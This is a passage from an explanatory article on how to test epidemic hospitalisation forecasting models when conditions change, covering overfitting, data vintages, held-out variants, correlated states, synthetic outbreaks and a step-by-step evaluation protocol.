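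The study also includes an older model, trained on 2008–2018 and tested on 2019, before the pandemic:

| | Training weeks, 2023–24 | Test, late 2024 | Older model, test on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.973 | 0.216 | 0.843 |
| RMSE, admissions | 6.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 |
| Mean percentage error | 6.1% | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| Average weekly admissions | 92 | 127 | 176 |

R² fell partly because admissions varied less in the 11 test weeks than in training. R² compares a model's errors with the variation in the data, so the same errors give a lower R² when the data vary less. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 admissions in the test weeks and 38 in training. If admissions had varied as much in the test weeks as in training, the same errors would have given an R² of about 0.62.

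The errors still almost quadrupled. Overfitting is more likely to be the main cause than a shift in conditions, because a random forest with 60 inputs and 91 training weeks can largely memorise those weeks. The percentage error in late 2024 was no worse than in 2019, when conditions had not changed. Admissions were higher in the test weeks than in training, so a model stuck at the old level would have forecast too few, but the forecasts were on average 8% too high. With only 11 test weeks and no persistence baseline, the study cannot rule out a shift, but it does not demonstrate one.

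A model may forecast a new regime badly because it overfitted its training weeks or because conditions changed. Separating these causes takes at least three scores: one for the training weeks, one for unseen weeks from the same regime, and one for the new regime. The difference between the first and second scores measures overfitting. The difference between the second and third measures the effect of the changed conditions, unless the later weeks were harder to forecast anyway. To check for that, researchers can train a second model on part of the new regime and test it on the rest. If the second model does just as badly, outdated training is not the problem.

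### Data vintages

A rolling-origin test with revised data gives the network figures that nobody had on the day of the forecast. Suppose Ohio recorded 100 admissions last week and first reports 96 this week, but late reports raise this week's count to 120. Admissions grew by 20% in the revised data, but seemed to be falling when the forecast was made. The most recent counts usually change the most, and a forecast depends on them more than on any others.

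A test with data vintages uses the figures as they stood on each forecast date. This can change the result, as Delphi found when its influenza model scored about 20% better with revised counts than with those available at the time. A good score on vintage data shows that the model would have forecast well with the information available then. But this design only works if someone saved the old versions, and it cannot remove the researchers' hindsight. Anyone who designs a model today knows that Omicron emerged, and a pretrained language model may have been trained on text about it.

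### Holding out a whole regime

If a test period contains four ordinary seasons and one change in conditions, the average score shows little about how well the model handled the change. Researchers can test this directly with a held-out regime, which means leaving the new conditions out of the training data and scoring the model only on them. For example, they train the network on data from before Delta and test it on Omicron, so the training data include neither variant.

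Researchers should take a network trained on data from before a new variant and test it on later data in two ways. Keeping the network's weights fixed shows how much of the relation it learned still holds under the new variant. Refitting it every week shows how quickly its accuracy recovers. Data from the new variant can still leak into the training set, because a variant reaches some states earlier than others. With a single national cutoff date, the training data may already include the variant's first weeks in New York. A good score shows only that the model forecast well through one particular change.

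R² can also be high when forecasts are far too high on average. Kuan tested the older model on 2019–2022, when pandemic restrictions suppressed enteroviruses. R² was 0.920, higher than for 2019 alone, but the forecasts averaged 84.4 admissions a week against an actual 64.5, which is 31% too high. (Another passage in the paper gives 11% for one-week forecasts in this test.) A rough calculation from the two averages puts the forecasts for 2020–2022 alone almost 90% too high. R² was still high because admissions fell from about 176 a week to 28, and a model that predicts most of such a large fall explains most of the variation.

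#### The proposal for stress tests

Lau and colleagues propose adding stress tests to shared benchmarks to measure how quickly and safely a model adapts. Researchers could train a model on COVID-19 data from before the variants and test it on Delta or Omicron, or simulate abrupt changes in reporting or interventions. Lau and colleagues also call for tests on unfamiliar pathogens and in regions with little data, and for checks of whether the stated uncertainty is realistic.

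This test would fill the gap that EpiCastBench and IDOBE leave, but so far it is only a proposal, and Lau and colleagues, who also developed CAPE, report no results from it. Data from the Delta and Omicron waves are also public. If every team develops its model with these two waves in mind, a good score will increasingly show that the model suits them rather than that it can handle the next variant. The test set would have to include changes that developers have not worked with.

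Simulated reporting changes take less work to study than real ones and are easier to repeat. Researchers can take a real series and multiply all counts after a chosen week by 1.43, as if hospitals had started to test everyone they admit. If the original counts were steady, a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest count, is wrong once and then correct the next week, while a model that projects further growth from the jump is wrong at least twice. Researchers can repeat the test in any state, at any point in a wave and with jumps of different sizes. Real reporting changes are often less tidy, since hospitals adopt a new rule at different times and often in the middle of a surge.

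### Live forecasts

In a live test such as FluSight, teams submit forecasts before the outcomes are known, so those outcomes can't leak into the models. A good score shows that the whole system worked under that season's conditions, including late data and rushed decisions.

Teams adjust their methods during a live forecasting season, so the score reflects the team as much as the model, and it may be unclear which version produced it. Researchers cannot repeat a live season with one part of the model removed, and the season may not include a regime change. Retrospective tests are therefore still necessary for finding out why a model works. A team could also run two versions live, adjusting one by hand and leaving the other alone.

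### How many independent tests there are

All these designs are open to the objection that results from different states are not independent. The imaginary dataset has 7,500 state-weeks but only one new variant, so a network that happens to handle that variant well will do well in most states at once. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) make this point about the US Forecast Hub in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, noting that its many forecasts are not independent because they cover places with similar transmission.

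A standard formula shows how serious the problem is. If the errors in any two of n states have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent states:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

With 50 states and a correlation (r) of 0.5 between them, the effective number of independent places is 1.96. With 3,000 counties and the same correlation, it rises only to 2.0, because it can never exceed 1/r. A p-value that treats thousands of state-weeks as independent will therefore be too small, and chance results can look significant.

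Test periods usually contain too few independent changes in conditions to show that a model generalises. A model with an even chance of beating the baseline at each change would win five out of five about 3% of the time, so it takes at least five straight wins to make luck an unlikely explanation. The COVID-19 pandemic had roughly five major variants, but several were close relatives and so were not fully independent tests. For now, each tested change is better treated as a case study than as part of a sample. Testing in countries that a variant reached at different times adds some information, as does testing on other diseases.

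#### Synthetic outbreaks

Béchade and colleagues tried to get around the shortage by simulating outbreaks in Covasim, a program that models individual people, with a population of one million and Sweden's age structure. They used an algorithm to choose, from 13 properties of the disease, the four that made the hospital curves differ most: the time from first symptoms to severe illness, the recovery time of people without symptoms, the share of infected people with symptoms, and the share of those who become severely ill. They set each property to half, equal to or double its normal value, which gave 81 diseases. They then combined each disease with four patterns of mobility: constant, seasonal, sudden lockdowns, and actual data from a Swedish region. This produced 324 outbreaks, each lasting 300 days.

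One team used fourteen models, none of them a neural network, to forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, and ranked them separately by the reproduction number on the day of the forecast. The rankings changed with the reproduction number and the forecast horizon, which an overall average would have hidden. VAR, a statistical model that forecasts hospital patients, cases and mobility together, had the best average rank on the weighted interval score (WIS). It did especially well when the reproduction number was above 1.2, but six other models beat it between 0.5 and 0.8. A mechanistic model with mobility data ranked first below 0.5 but behind seven others between 1.2 and 3. Mechanistic models ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while autoregressive models ranked worse.

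The team then tested the models on real COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020, and their rankings changed considerably. On the WIS at 14 days, VAR fell from first to fifth of the 14 models, and linear regression rose from 13th to third. The rank correlation between the synthetic and real-data results is only about 0.3, by a rough calculation from the published averages. A median ensemble was more dependable, coming close to the best on the synthetic outbreaks and having the best rank on three of four measures in the real data. At 14 days, its average percentage error was 27%, compared with 38% for a baseline that repeats the last week's average.

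Synthetic outbreaks therefore seem useful for finding the phases in which a model is weak, but they seem to be a poor guide for choosing between models. All 324 outbreaks also share Covasim's assumptions, so they are not independent tests of how a model would do in a real epidemic.

This evaluation doesn't isolate regime changes either. The lockdowns change transmission suddenly, but the scores depend on the current reproduction number, not on how recently it changed. The disease keeps the same properties throughout each outbreak, so no new variant appears. The main test also assumes perfect reporting. Delaying the case and mobility data made forecasts worse, particularly VAR's. Researchers could extend the method by introducing a variant or a new testing rule partway through each simulation and scoring the weeks after it.

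### A usable protocol

A team that wants to know whether its model can handle changed conditions could test it as follows:

1. Write down the model, its settings and the retraining rule before looking at the test period. "Refit every Monday on the last two years" is a rule. "Refit when necessary" is not, unless the team also defines the alarm.
2. Run a rolling-origin test with data vintages that starts well before the first known change. Run it once with the retraining rule and once with a frozen model.
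3. Include simple baselines: persistence, the same week of the previous year, and a small statistical or mechanistic model with the same retraining rule.
4. Report the WIS separately for each horizon and for growth, peak, decline and quiet weeks. Define the phases from the final data, and use them only for scoring.
5. Report coverage from four weeks before to eight weeks after each turning point or known change. Count outcomes above and below the intervals separately, because a hospital needs to know about missed surges in particular.
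6. Measure recovery time as the number of weeks until the percentage error returns to its usual range from before the change and stays there for three weeks.
7. Keep abnormal periods in the test. If there is a good reason to leave one out, as with the influenza seasons that COVID-19 disrupted, publish the results with and without it.
8. State how many separate changes the test contains and give the result for each. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole seasons or changes instead of single weeks.

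The measure of recovery time should not rely on relative WIS alone, because a model that misses a surge can still beat a persistence forecast, as in the earlier growth example, and would then seem to need no recovery.
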